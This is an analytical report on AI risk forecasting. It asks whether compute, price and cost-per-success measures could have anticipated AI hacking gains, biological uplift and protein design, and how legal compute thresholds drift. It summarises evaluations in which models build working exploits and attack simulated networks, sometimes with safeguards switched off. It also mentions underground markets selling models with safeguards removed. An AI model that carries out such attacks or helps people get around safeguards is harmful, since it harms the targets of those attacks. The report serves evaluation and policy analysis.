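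Some sceptics had said that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equal. Epoch AI attributed this view partly to benchmarks where both scored close to the maximum, and partly to tests of an early version of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5.

Harder benchmarks separated the models clearly. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, gave models 898 known flaws in widely used software and two hours for each. Mythos Preview turned 157 of them into working attacks, and Opus 4.6 turned 15. On another set of 41 flaws in a browser component, Mythos Preview gained full control in 21 cases. No other model did so with the same tools. Cheng and colleagues work with Anthropic, which ran these trials of its own models, but academic researchers designed both benchmarks, and those who designed the second checked the results.

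The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Disclosures of serious flaws by 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing paid for a lot of searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. The startup AISLE said that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws was mostly that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws matter, which still saves reviewers a lot of time.

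A surge in discovered flaws can come from a better model or from more money spent on running models. Total spending on inference would have been useful here, but none of the four cost measures captures it.

### What the public could have known before April

The clearest public clue was a rise in price. Todd notes that Mythos cost about five times as much as earlier models, which suggested to him that it was about five times larger. If Anthropic trained it on a similar amount of text, it also took about five times as much compute to train.

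That would account for much of the jump. At an illustrative growth rate of 15x a year for effective compute, a fivefold increase equals about seven months of growth. Mythos came two months after Opus 4.6, so it should have been about five months ahead of trend. A five-month lead is well inside Epoch AI's interval and fits Anthropic's own index of general ability, on which, according to Todd, Mythos made about six months of progress in two.

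Mowshowitz reaches a similar view in *Claude Mythos #3*. He thinks Mythos was on trend given its size, and that the real break was the renewed ability to make models bigger.

The match may be partly luck, though. A fivefold jump in compute should have lifted general ability as well, but outside estimates put Mythos on trend on Epoch AI's general index. Todd also thought Anthropic might have been catching up after lagging behind. Another problem for the compute explanation is that the two versions of Mythos Preview presumably shared the same pretraining, yet the later one was much better at hacking. Compute and training cost up to the end of pretraining therefore could not have determined how dangerous the model would be.

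Even if compute was the main cause, the public learned of it too late. Todd had to infer the model's size from its price, and customers could see the price only once the model existed. The other measures did no better:

| Measure | What outsiders could see before April 2026 | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | Rental prices rising since October | Pointed the wrong way |
| Training cost | Anthropic's total spending growing quickly, no figure for this model | General direction, no date |
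| Algorithmic efficiency | No current estimate for Anthropic | None |
| Price per token | Steady falls for existing abilities | None |
| Pretraining loss | Nothing, because Anthropic did not publish its losses until December 2026 | None |
| AISI's hacking tests | Time horizons doubling every 4.7 months | Right direction, too slow |

The last row was the most useful warning, though it isn't a cost measure. Opus 4.6 completed half the steps of The Last Ones on average before any model had finished it. Someone watching that partial score could have guessed that a complete attack was close. Anthropic had better information than anyone outside, since it knew how much compute it was using and could test each version during training.

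### The cost of one successful attack

Irregular has proposed a measure closer to what an attacker cares about, called cost per success. It applies cost per completed task to attacks, dividing the total spent on all attempts by the number of successes. The result depends on how long each attempt may run. If the budget per attempt is very small, almost every attempt fails, so each success costs a lot. If it is very large, much of the money goes to attempts that took a wrong turn early and will never recover. Cost per success is lowest somewhere in between.

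That low point can be well below the budget at which a model succeeds most often. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. If every attempt used its full budget, the longer attempts would cost 25 times as much and succeed six times as often, so each success would cost about four times as much. An attacker short of money would make many short attempts, but this works only if a short attempt can solve the task and failures don't alert the target.

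The best public example comes from smart contracts, programs that hold and move cryptocurrency automatically. The cryptocurrency they hold has a market price, so researchers can compare the cost of an attack with what it would earn. In 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues ran agents in a simulator against 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. One attempt with GPT-5 on each contract cost $3,476, or $1.22 per attempt. GPT-5 found two flaws, at a cost of $1,738 each, and the attacks would have earned an average of $1,847 each, for a profit of $109 per success.

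A rise of just over 6% in token prices would have wiped out that profit, and two successes are too few for a reliable average. The result also depended on narrowing more than 9.4 million contracts to 2,849, since attacking the full set at $1.22 each would have cost about $11.5 million. Still, a real attacker used one of the flaws to take about $1,000 four days after an agent found it.

The median number of tokens needed for a successful attack also fell by 70.2% across four generations of Claude models, so the same compute produced 3.4 times as many successes as six months earlier. From Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, the study reports a fall of 65.8%, or 2.9 times as many successes for the same compute. These gains are equivalent to roughly 9x to 11x a year, before any cut in the price of a token.

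The money that agents could have stolen grew even faster. In a 2026 update to the study, Cheng and colleagues found that it had doubled every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5, and Mythos Preview reached $35 million in simulation. The amount stolen is a poor indicator of skill, because the update covered only 12 attacks, and in the 2025 version two contracts accounted for 92% of the value.

The newest costs come from a much harder test. AISI spent five months building a range called Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The Last Ones had a weak route built in for models to find. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Zero Energy has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's models solved it the first time AISI tested them on it, and AISI's chief executive, Henry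 de Zoete, said the institute had expected it to last much longer.

The costs below are from Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | Runs that succeeded | Median cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | No successes | No successes |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | $429 | 42.6 hours |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | $168 | 15.4 hours |

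The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. From one model to the next, the typical cost fell 2.6-fold within a few months. Two data points aren't enough to estimate a yearly rate, and GPT-6 Astra's figure leaves out runs that didn't finish.

AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. A criminal using the public version would run into refusals and have to spend more, or might fail completely.

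The table also shows the main weakness of cost per success as an early warning. The measure can't be calculated until a model succeeds at least once. Its first value here was $429, which almost any criminal group could pay. There was no period in which the attack was possible but too expensive, so a forecaster waiting for the cost to fall would have had no warning. Partial scores, such as the number of steps a model completes for a given budget, would show progress before the first success.

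Cost per success is more useful after the first success, particularly for judging what weaker models could do. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a developer who uses a tenth of the training compute needs about 25 times as much inference to get the same result. If that ratio held here, a model with a tenth of GPT-6.2 Astra's training compute could solve Zero Energy for about $4,200, which an organised gang could still afford. But MIRI also finds that performance levels off past a certain number of tokens, and that larger models gain more from each token on long, hard tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures suggest that some models can't get through the range at any price a tester would pay.

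The fifth measure is cost per success. An independent tester can calculate it without knowing anything about a model's training, and it combines price, token use and skill in one number. However, it can't be measured before the model is trained, and it leaves out the attacker's own time and the work of choosing targets. Its most important result for hacking so far is that money stops being much of an obstacle almost as soon as a model can do the job, and access to the model then determines who can use the ability.

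### The rise in attacks from September 2026

Events in the autumn support that conclusion. NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) dates the change to September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 24 November 2026) reported that organisations in several sectors had suffered attacks from people using "agentic offensive frameworks". These programs, designed for testing an organisation's own security, let an AI agent run hacking tools by itself. The most prominent, Artex, was reportedly used in an incident at the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

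The NCSC says the frameworks have made attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper. It attributes the lower cost largely to the wide availability of the frameworks, which attackers combine with cheap, capable open models or with access from illegal resellers. It also says the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw.

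The size of the rise is uncertain. Martin's article gives no counts, and the frameworks are easy to detect, so defenders may notice these attacks more often than others. Earlier statements also seem to conflict with the NCSC's dates. Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* on 22 September that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts still saw no rise in exploitation to match the surge in discovered flaws.

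Both accounts can be true. The November warning was about attackers using the many newly discovered flaws, while the NCSC's later post describes attacks on old, familiar ones. Incident reports also take weeks to arrive.

At first sight, the open-weight lag predicted the timing. Open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on hacking tests, so a forecaster in April could have expected them to match Mythos Preview between August and November, and the rise began in September.

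But the attacks didn't need a model as good as Mythos Preview. If the weaknesses were old and the tools gave attackers no new abilities, a weaker model could have carried out the attacks. The open-weight GLM-5.2, available by June, matched Claude Opus 4.5 on long simulated attacks. A forecast of when open models would match Opus 4.5 would have given early summer. Adding time for attackers to adopt those models also gives roughly September, but nobody knew in advance which level of ability would be enough.

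Resellers make the lag between closed and open models even less useful, because someone who buys illegal access to a closed model doesn't have to wait for an open one. The official price per token is also a poor guide to what that person pays.

Token prices were a worse predictor than the lag. They had been falling for years, with no unusual change in September. AISI's average hacking attempt had cost only about $10 even with 50 million tokens, so a further price cut would hardly have changed who could afford one. Rented chips were getting more expensive at the time, so cheaper hardware can't explain the rise either.

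People who watched attackers gave better warning. In 2025 the NCSC called it almost certain that by 2027 AI tools would help attackers exploit known flaws, which would increase attacks on systems that nobody had updated. The forecast was right about the kind of attack and imprecise only about the date. In July 2026, Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* drew on interviews with researchers to report that three barriers were starting to fall: restricted access, high costs and attackers' lack of reason to change their methods. Underground markets were selling models with their safeguards removed, and hackers were getting used to working with AI. The article gave about two months' warning, and cost was only one of the three barriers it identified.

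Zero Energy offers another chance to test the lag. GPT-6 Astra was already the top model on Epoch AI's index in September, so a comparable open-weight model would appear between about January and April 2027 if the lag is four to seven months. The NCSC has already told all organisations that the progress of frontier models has changed the risks they face, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published on the day of AISI's results.

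## Biological risk and small, cheaply trained models

A hacking agent can do its whole job on a computer, so running it accounts for nearly the full cost of an attack. Making a biological weapon also takes a laboratory, materials and hands-on skill, which cheaper computation doesn't provide. Some of the AI models that might help are also far smaller than the ones compute-based measures track, which is why Heim and Pilz treated biology as the likely exception to their rule that the largest spenders encounter dangerous capabilities first.

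### Two kinds of model

General language models learn biology from the papers, textbooks and web pages in their training text. Specialised models train on biological data, such as strings of letters that represent genes or proteins. Some predict a single property, such as the shape a protein folds into. Others, called protein language models, learn patterns in protein sequences much as GPT models learn patterns in sentences, and researchers then adapt them to many tasks.

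The table compares the two kinds. Its costs are for repeating each run today on rented H100s, at 25% utilisation and $2 an hour.

| Model | Kind | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost today |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold (first version) | Specialised, predicts protein shapes | about 10^20 | about $225 |
| ESM2-15B | Protein language model | at least 10^22 | from $22,000 |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | Protein language model | 6 × 10^23 | $1.4 million |
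| Largest biology models known in early 2026 | Specialised | about 10^24 | $2.3 million |
| GPT-4o | General | 1 to 5 × 10^25 | $22 million to $112 million |
| Grok 4 | General | 5 × 10^26 | $1.1 billion |

The early 2026 figure comes from Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, which catalogues 1,196 models released since September 2024. Epoch AI estimates that a training run of 10^24 FLOP costs in the high millions of dollars. That is several times the figure in the table, possibly because small teams use chips less efficiently or pay more for them. Even at that price, the run would cost about a hundredth as much as the largest runs for general models.

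Training compute for biological models is also growing more slowly than it once did. Just after the US government first regulated these models, Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* estimated that their training compute had grown 8- to 10-fold a year for six years. A later Epoch AI analysis found that growth had slowed from about 2021, to 3.7x a year for the largest protein language models and 2.2x for the largest models that predict specific properties. If compute had kept growing 3.7x a year after xTrimoPGLM-100B, which finished training in mid-2023, it would have reached about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP by early 2026, more than ten times the largest known value. But companies may have larger models that they haven't described, and most entries in the catalogue have no compute estimate.

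Epoch AI usually focuses its reports on compute, but not in biology, where it thinks data supply and quality limit progress more than compute does. It thinks compute may matter even less for misuse.

Universities build most of the specialised models and tend to share them. About 23% of the models in the catalogue have published parameters, and 58% have published the code needed to run them. Only 1.4% of the specialised models have any documented safeguards, compared with 95% of leading general models. If developers publish a model as soon as they finish it, any new ability it has becomes widely affordable that same day.

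### What general models know

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) measures how well a person or model can solve practical problems in virology experiments. Each question lists several statements, and the test-taker must pick out all the true ones and no others, so guessing rarely works. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 result in which the leading reasoning model beat 94% of expert virologists, even on questions in the experts' own specialities.

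SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats, evaluated OpenAI's model in its June 2026 *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. The model scored higher than every human expert on all four tests of biological knowledge, including the VCT. On a test of knowledge that only a handful of specialists hold, it scored 68%, nine points above GPT-5.5. It could also rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers describing them, and its versions recovered 82% of the originals' performance on average. The skill needed to build specialised models is therefore becoming easier to obtain, and compute figures for those models would not show this.

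Knowledge of this kind seems to rise with a model's general ability, so effective compute at the frontier should give some warning of it. However, neither study compared scores with training compute. The tests also have less and less room to measure improvement, and once a model outscores every expert, a higher score is weak evidence of what a person could do with its help.

### From the screen to the laboratory

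Zhang and colleagues tested people as well as models. Ten participants without a scientific background answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific training and could program but were new to complex biological experiments, each did a longer computing task, either with AI or with only the internet. Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, which suggests that people weren't using the models' full abilities.

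The study was small, participants knew which condition they were in, and a few found some of the questions online. It also took place entirely on a screen.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the same question in a working laboratory. The 153 volunteers, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that represented the skills needed for a demanding virology project. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters off, and 76 to use the internet alone. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

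Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Because so few people succeeded, the interval for the ratio of success rates is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62. The results are consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks, an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI raises the chance of success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. When they split the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group was ahead on 21. People with AI started more often and got further, but they rarely finished.

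Both studies used much the same generation of models, so the difference between a fourfold gain in accuracy on questions and a gain of perhaps 1.4-fold in success at laboratory tasks probably comes from the kind of work involved. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to matter. Participants in both arms of the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone handle equipment teaches things that text can't. Between the second week and the eighth, participants with AI became somewhat less confident in it, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped them.

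Biologists and superforecasters had predicted much higher completion rates for the core tasks, 12% in the internet group and 27% in the AI group. Forecasts of hacking scores had been too low.

The trial could understate or overstate the danger. It used models from mid-2025, and SecureBio's results show how far models' biological knowledge has advanced since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the trial as a worst case, because later tools may be easier to use or may control laboratory equipment directly. But they supplied the laboratory and all the materials, and they split the work into separate tasks. Someone acting alone and in secret would have to arrange all of this first.

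It may also be a mistake to focus on novices, because people with some training can spot wrong answers and ask better questions. SecureBio's own experts judged that GPT-5.6 Sol gave experts meaningful help, although people still had to supply judgement that the model lacked. Neither trial measured how much a model helps moderately trained people.

### General models that design proteins

Until recently, researchers used specialised models to design new proteins. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general models can do this by reasoning and writing code. The task was to design small proteins that attach to a chosen target, a common early step in developing a drug.

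凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-6.2 proposed three-dimensional shapes for proteins to fit five targets. Specialised models then worked out the sequences and chose which candidates to test. Of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory, 35 (10.9%) attached to their target, with at least one success for every target. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported 19%, though on a different set of targets. In a second experiment, GPT-6 rewrote parts of existing proteins, and about two-thirds of the new versions still worked. This was an easier task because the starting proteins already attached to their targets.

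A general model is thus approaching the specialised ones but still relies on them, and ranking the two kinds of model by compute gives the wrong order for this skill. GPT-6 probably cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, while the most expensive specialised models cost a few million. An unreleased OpenAI model has since scored 43.7% on a computer-based design test, against RFdiffusion's 27.8%, but nobody has yet confirmed that lead in the laboratory. OpenAI itself wrote in *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*, which describes a small protein model, that it is often unclear whether gains on such tests carry over to real use.

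### The 10^23 trigger

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that made companies report to the government on their largest models, including how they tested them for dangerous abilities. The general threshold for reporting was 10^26 FLOP of training compute, but for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data" it was 10^23, a thousand times lower. CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* pointed out that specialised biological models would face closer oversight than general ones.

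The order gave no reason for the gap, but it may be that general models at the time had to be very large before anyone worried about what they knew, while a specialised model could do expert work on a small budget. In Epoch AI's early list, one biological model, xTrimoPGLM-100B, exceeded the 10^23 threshold by a factor of six, and more than a dozen others were within a factor of ten of the threshold. Companies such as Meta and Google DeepMind were using ten to a hundred times as much compute on their other models as on their protein models. The thousandfold gap was therefore strict, because it set a threshold that an ordinary research group could reach. At today's rental prices, 10^23 FLOP costs about $225,000.

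The trigger missed models in several ways:

- **Size is a poor sign of ability.** AlphaFold 2 transformed its field in 2020 with about 3% of the trigger's compute. The developers of PoET-2, a protein model with 182 million parameters, say in *A multimodal foundation model for controllable protein generation and representation learning* that it outperforms models many times larger with a fraction of the compute.
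- **"Primarily" left a gap.** Galactica-120B, a language model from 2022, took more than 10^23 FLOP and trained partly on protein data, but mostly on text, so it would probably have been exempt. Epoch AI calculated that a general model of 10^25 FLOP could take in every known protein sequence, about 7 billion of them, and still escape both triggers.
- **New models start from old ones.** About a fifth of the models in Epoch AI's 2026 catalogue are adaptations of an existing model. Adapting one takes little compute of its own.

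The gap in the wording has since grown. *AMix-2* (2026) describes a single model that handles both proteins and ordinary text, and it is hard to say what such a model is "primarily" trained on.

There is still a case for the trigger, because more compute does help when the methods are the same. xTrimoPGLM-100B beat smaller protein models on most benchmarks, and OpenAI found that larger versions of its protein model improved predictably. *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (2024) treats the order's limits as a way to pick out models for extra scrutiny, a more modest aim than measuring danger. A regulator could accept some misses in exchange for a number that developers can calculate in advance. But in biology the misses include some of the most capable models, and the trigger would have caught almost nothing in 2023. The order never got a long test because President Trump rescinded it in January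 2025, and the AI policy database AGORA lists it as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

### Measures that help, and limits outside computing

None of the four cost measures gives much warning in biology. A new specialised model may cost less than a house, so cheaper chips hardly change who can build one. Price per token matters even less. The heaviest AI user in Hong and colleagues' trial used 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks, which would have cost about $53 even at GPT-4's 2023 price. That person also spent up to 156 hours in a fully equipped laboratory. Spending more on tokens didn't help either, since participants who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at the task where Hong and colleagues could check this. In hacking, by contrast, each doubling of the token budget raised success rates.

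For general models, an index of overall ability is the most useful early signal of biological knowledge. The best evidence of practical help comes from trials that measure how far people get. Partial progress is worth tracking in these trials, as it was on AISI's simulated networks, because if AI is going to raise completion rates, the lead at the intermediate steps should widen first. But trials are slow. This one ended in August 2025, and developers had released stronger models by the time its results came out in February 2026.

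For specialised models, it is more useful to ask who has the data than how much training costs. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) attributes AI's slower gains in biology than in mathematics or physics to the field's dependence on laboratory work. That work also produces the field's new data. Some developers already leave sequences from dangerous organisms out of their training data. Epoch AI notes that if such a developer publishes its model, someone who has the missing data can train the ability back in, so the protection depends on controlling access to that data.

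The 2023 order dealt with these limits in other sections, which had no FLOP figure. It required agencies to review their own datasets for material that could help someone make a weapon, and it required the government to set standards for how companies that sell synthetic DNA check orders and customers (Federal Register, 2023). Agencies that fund biological research then had to require their grant holders to buy only from companies that met the standards. A check on DNA orders works the same way whether the customer got help from a model trained with 10^20 FLOP, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP or a textbook.

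## What legal compute thresholds count and how they drift

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law places extra duties on a developer. The 2023 US executive order set two thresholds, 10^23 FLOP for biological models and 10^26 FLOP for all others, and President Trump ended both when he rescinded the order. Three US states have since written the 10^26 threshold into their own laws, and the European Union and South Korea also have compute thresholds. Each threshold is a fixed number of operations, but every year developers can train a more capable model with the same number.

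### The lines in late 2026

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. According to a comparison of frontier AI laws by METR (2026), developers have had to comply since August 2025, and the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules a year later. The Office can exempt a model above the threshold or include one below it. An annex to the Act lists other criteria the Office may consider, such as benchmark results, the size of the training data and whether the model has at least 10,000 business users.

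American states use a threshold ten times higher. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the state's RAISE Act, and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copy that definition almost word for word. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also ties some safety duties to training compute, and the government set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP by decree.

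| Rule | Compute line | Money test | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None | August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | $500 million in revenue for most duties | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | 10^26 | Same as California | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10^26 | Same as California | January 2027, safety frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
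| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26 | None for these duties | January 2026 |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26 | None | Rescinded in January 2025 |

The 2023 order also set a reporting rule for the machines that could do the training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes the rule as covering clusters that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second over very fast internal connections. A cluster at that threshold would need about 12 days at peak speed to reach 10^26 operations. Ansari argues that the order showed governments can run a compute-based reporting system, although nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if a company tried to cheat.

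More states may follow. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the three state laws and describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to publish safety frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

### What counts as training compute

Developers and regulators have no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Published estimates usually cover only the final pretraining run, but the three state laws also count any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The EU Act's explanatory text counts all activities meant to improve a model before release, including generating synthetic training data.

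The state definitions leave out experiments and abandoned runs, although final training runs took only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. The definitions also exclude the computation a model uses after release, so a reasoning model that runs for an hour before answering counts the same as one that answers at once.

Laws and guidelines differ on when fine-tuning makes a company responsible for the modified model. California and New York regulate a developer only if it has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations itself, so a start-up that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model stays outside the law. Under a rule of thumb in the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model takes on the developer's duties if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. The guidelines are not binding, but the Institute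 for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* points out that they carry weight because the Commission is the only enforcer. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated a covered model fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations as a new covered model.

Both fine-tuning thresholds are too high to catch some of the changes that matter most. DeepSeek turned its V3 model into the reasoning model R1 with only about 5% of the GPU-hours it had used to train V3. Another company could have made the same change without coming near the one-third threshold.

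*(Training) Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 paper by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, recommends counting only pretraining compute. They argued that research linking compute to performance covers pretraining alone, that fine-tuning usually adds about 1% and at most about 14%, and that regulators would have to measure again every time someone fine-tuned a model. R1's 5% fits their range. But they also cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can raise performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. If so, a developer can pretrain a model just under the threshold, add a few per cent more compute, and match a model trained with several times the threshold. Developers have put far more compute into reinforcement learning since 2024, so the state laws' broader count was probably the better choice.

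Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data adds little to a distilled model's total. Suppose a developer collects 100 billion tokens from a teacher model the size of DeepSeek-R1, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token. At roughly two operations per parameter, generating the text takes about 7 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the EU threshold. The student's abilities come largely from the compute used to train the teacher, which the rules don't add to the student's total.

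### Revenue and dollar tests

In the three states, a developer's duties depend on its revenue. Any company above 10^26 must publish basic information about each new frontier model and report serious incidents. Only companies that, with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year must also publish and follow a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Illinois will also require these larger companies to hire independent auditors every year, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls the first requirement of its kind.

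A revenue test protects small companies, but revenue is a weak indicator of how dangerous a model is. A 10^26 run costs about $225 million at 25% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour. A new laboratory with enough investment could pay for that before selling anything, and would then face only the lighter duties. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), published three months before California's governor signed SB 53, advised against generic tests of company size. It cited DeepSeek as a small company that built a highly influential model.

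Earlier bills set the threshold by training cost. According to a California Assembly analysis, SB 1047 would have covered only models that both took more than 10^26 operations to train and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Today the FLOP test would be the harder one to meet, since $100 million buys only about 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP at the same rental price and utilisation. If FLOP per dollar keeps growing 1.49x a year, a 10^26 run will cost less than $100 million in about two years. From then on, the dollar test would have been the harder one, and each year developers could have trained larger models without being covered.

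Prices also move in the short term. H100 rental prices rose almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026. SB 1047 would have fixed the price at the start of training, so developers would have known which price applied, but they could have gained by choosing when to start.

New York's original RAISE Act went furthest in covering distilled models. According to Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*, it covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute, as well as models distilled from them. Under the New York State Senate bill, a developer counted as large if it had spent more than $5 million on compute for at least one such model and more than $100 million in total. DeepSeek-V3's official run cost $5.6 million, so a distilled model with the same compute cost would only just have passed the $5 million test.

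Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment that removed these provisions. AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* dates the signing to 27 March 2026. The amendment also replaced the test based on compute spending with a $500 million revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Companies now have a single set of definitions across the states, but those definitions don't mention distillation, so New York lost the only rule that dealt directly with the cheapest way to copy a frontier model.

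### How many models are above the lines

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, and the number has certainly grown since. Renting the compute for a training run of that size costs about $22 million, less than either Z.ai or MiniMax spent on final training runs in a year.

There is much less public information about models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26, which is clearly over the threshold. GPT-4.5 could be on either side, because Epoch AI's assumptions about its chips and training time give between 8 × 10^25 and 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP at 25% utilisation. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5, but OpenAI has not published a figure for either.

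GPT-5 may have used less than 10^26 operations in total, since Epoch AI thinks it took less compute than GPT-4.5. If so, it would not have qualified as a frontier model under the definition California adopted a month after GPT-5's release.

Chinese open-weight models are probably well below the compute threshold in the state laws. Z.ai spent about $27 million on final runs in the year to September 2025, enough for roughly 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP across all its models. Its later GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, was only six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. Unless Z.ai's budget for a single run has grown about eightfold, GLM-5.3 is not a frontier model under any of the three state laws.

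### How far a fixed line drifts

Better methods reduce the compute that an ability needs, so a model with that ability eventually fits under any fixed line. The time this takes is:

> Years = log(compute needed today ÷ compute threshold) ÷ log(yearly efficiency gain)

If an ability needs just over 10^26 FLOP today, the states' thresholds cover the first model to have it but almost immediately stop covering later models that reproduce it. The EU threshold covers them for longer because it is ten times lower. The table uses Epoch AI's older estimate of 3x a year and the two ends of MIRI's range for catch-up progress. Its last column shows when a company could reproduce the ability in one year on 100 rented H100s, which would cost about $1.8 million at $2 an hour.

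| Yearly gain in efficiency | Falls below 10^25 FLOP | Needs only 100 H100s for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 2.1 years | 4.4 years |
| 16x | 10 months | 21 months |
| 60x | under 7 months | 14 months |

Rates of 16x or more may not last for years, and small developers may gain less than the average from better methods. Still, an ability that first appears at 10^26 FLOP could probably be trained below the EU's 10^25 FLOP line in less than two years, since even Ho's more moderate guess of 10x a year would bring it down to the line in one year.

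Drift can also be measured by how strong a model can get without crossing the threshold. If methods improve 3x a year, a model that stays just under a fixed FLOP threshold gains 27x in effective compute over three years. Under a fixed dollar threshold adjusted for inflation, the gain is about 89x, because chips also provide 1.49x more compute per dollar each year (3 × 1.49 = 4.47, and 4.47 cubed is 89). If the legal limit isn't adjusted for inflation, the gain is about 82x. If methods improve 10x a year, the three-year gain is 1,000x under the FLOP threshold and about 3,300x under the inflation-adjusted dollar threshold.

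Effective compute at the frontier grows roughly 15x a year on the illustrative figures used earlier. A 27x increase therefore equals about 15 months of frontier progress, and an 89x increase about 20 months. A dollar threshold drifts faster than a compute threshold, but most of the drift in both comes from better methods, which neither takes into account.

### Should a line rise or fall?

A compute threshold has to fall as fast as methods improve to keep covering the same capability. A threshold that starts at 10^26 and falls 3x a year would reach 3.7 × 10^24 after three years. A training run of that size would then cost about $2.5 million, so the rule would cover universities and start-ups. A threshold meant to cover only the largest developers would have to rise with training compute, which grows 5x a year. It would reach about 1.3 × 10^28 in the same three years, about 3,400 times the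 falling threshold.

Heim and Koessler see efficiency gains as a reason to lower a compute threshold. They would raise it if regulators learned that the models it covers pose little risk, or if cheaper computation brought so many small companies above it that supervising them cost too much. They add that the right level also depends on how many people want to misuse AI and how well society can cope with attacks.

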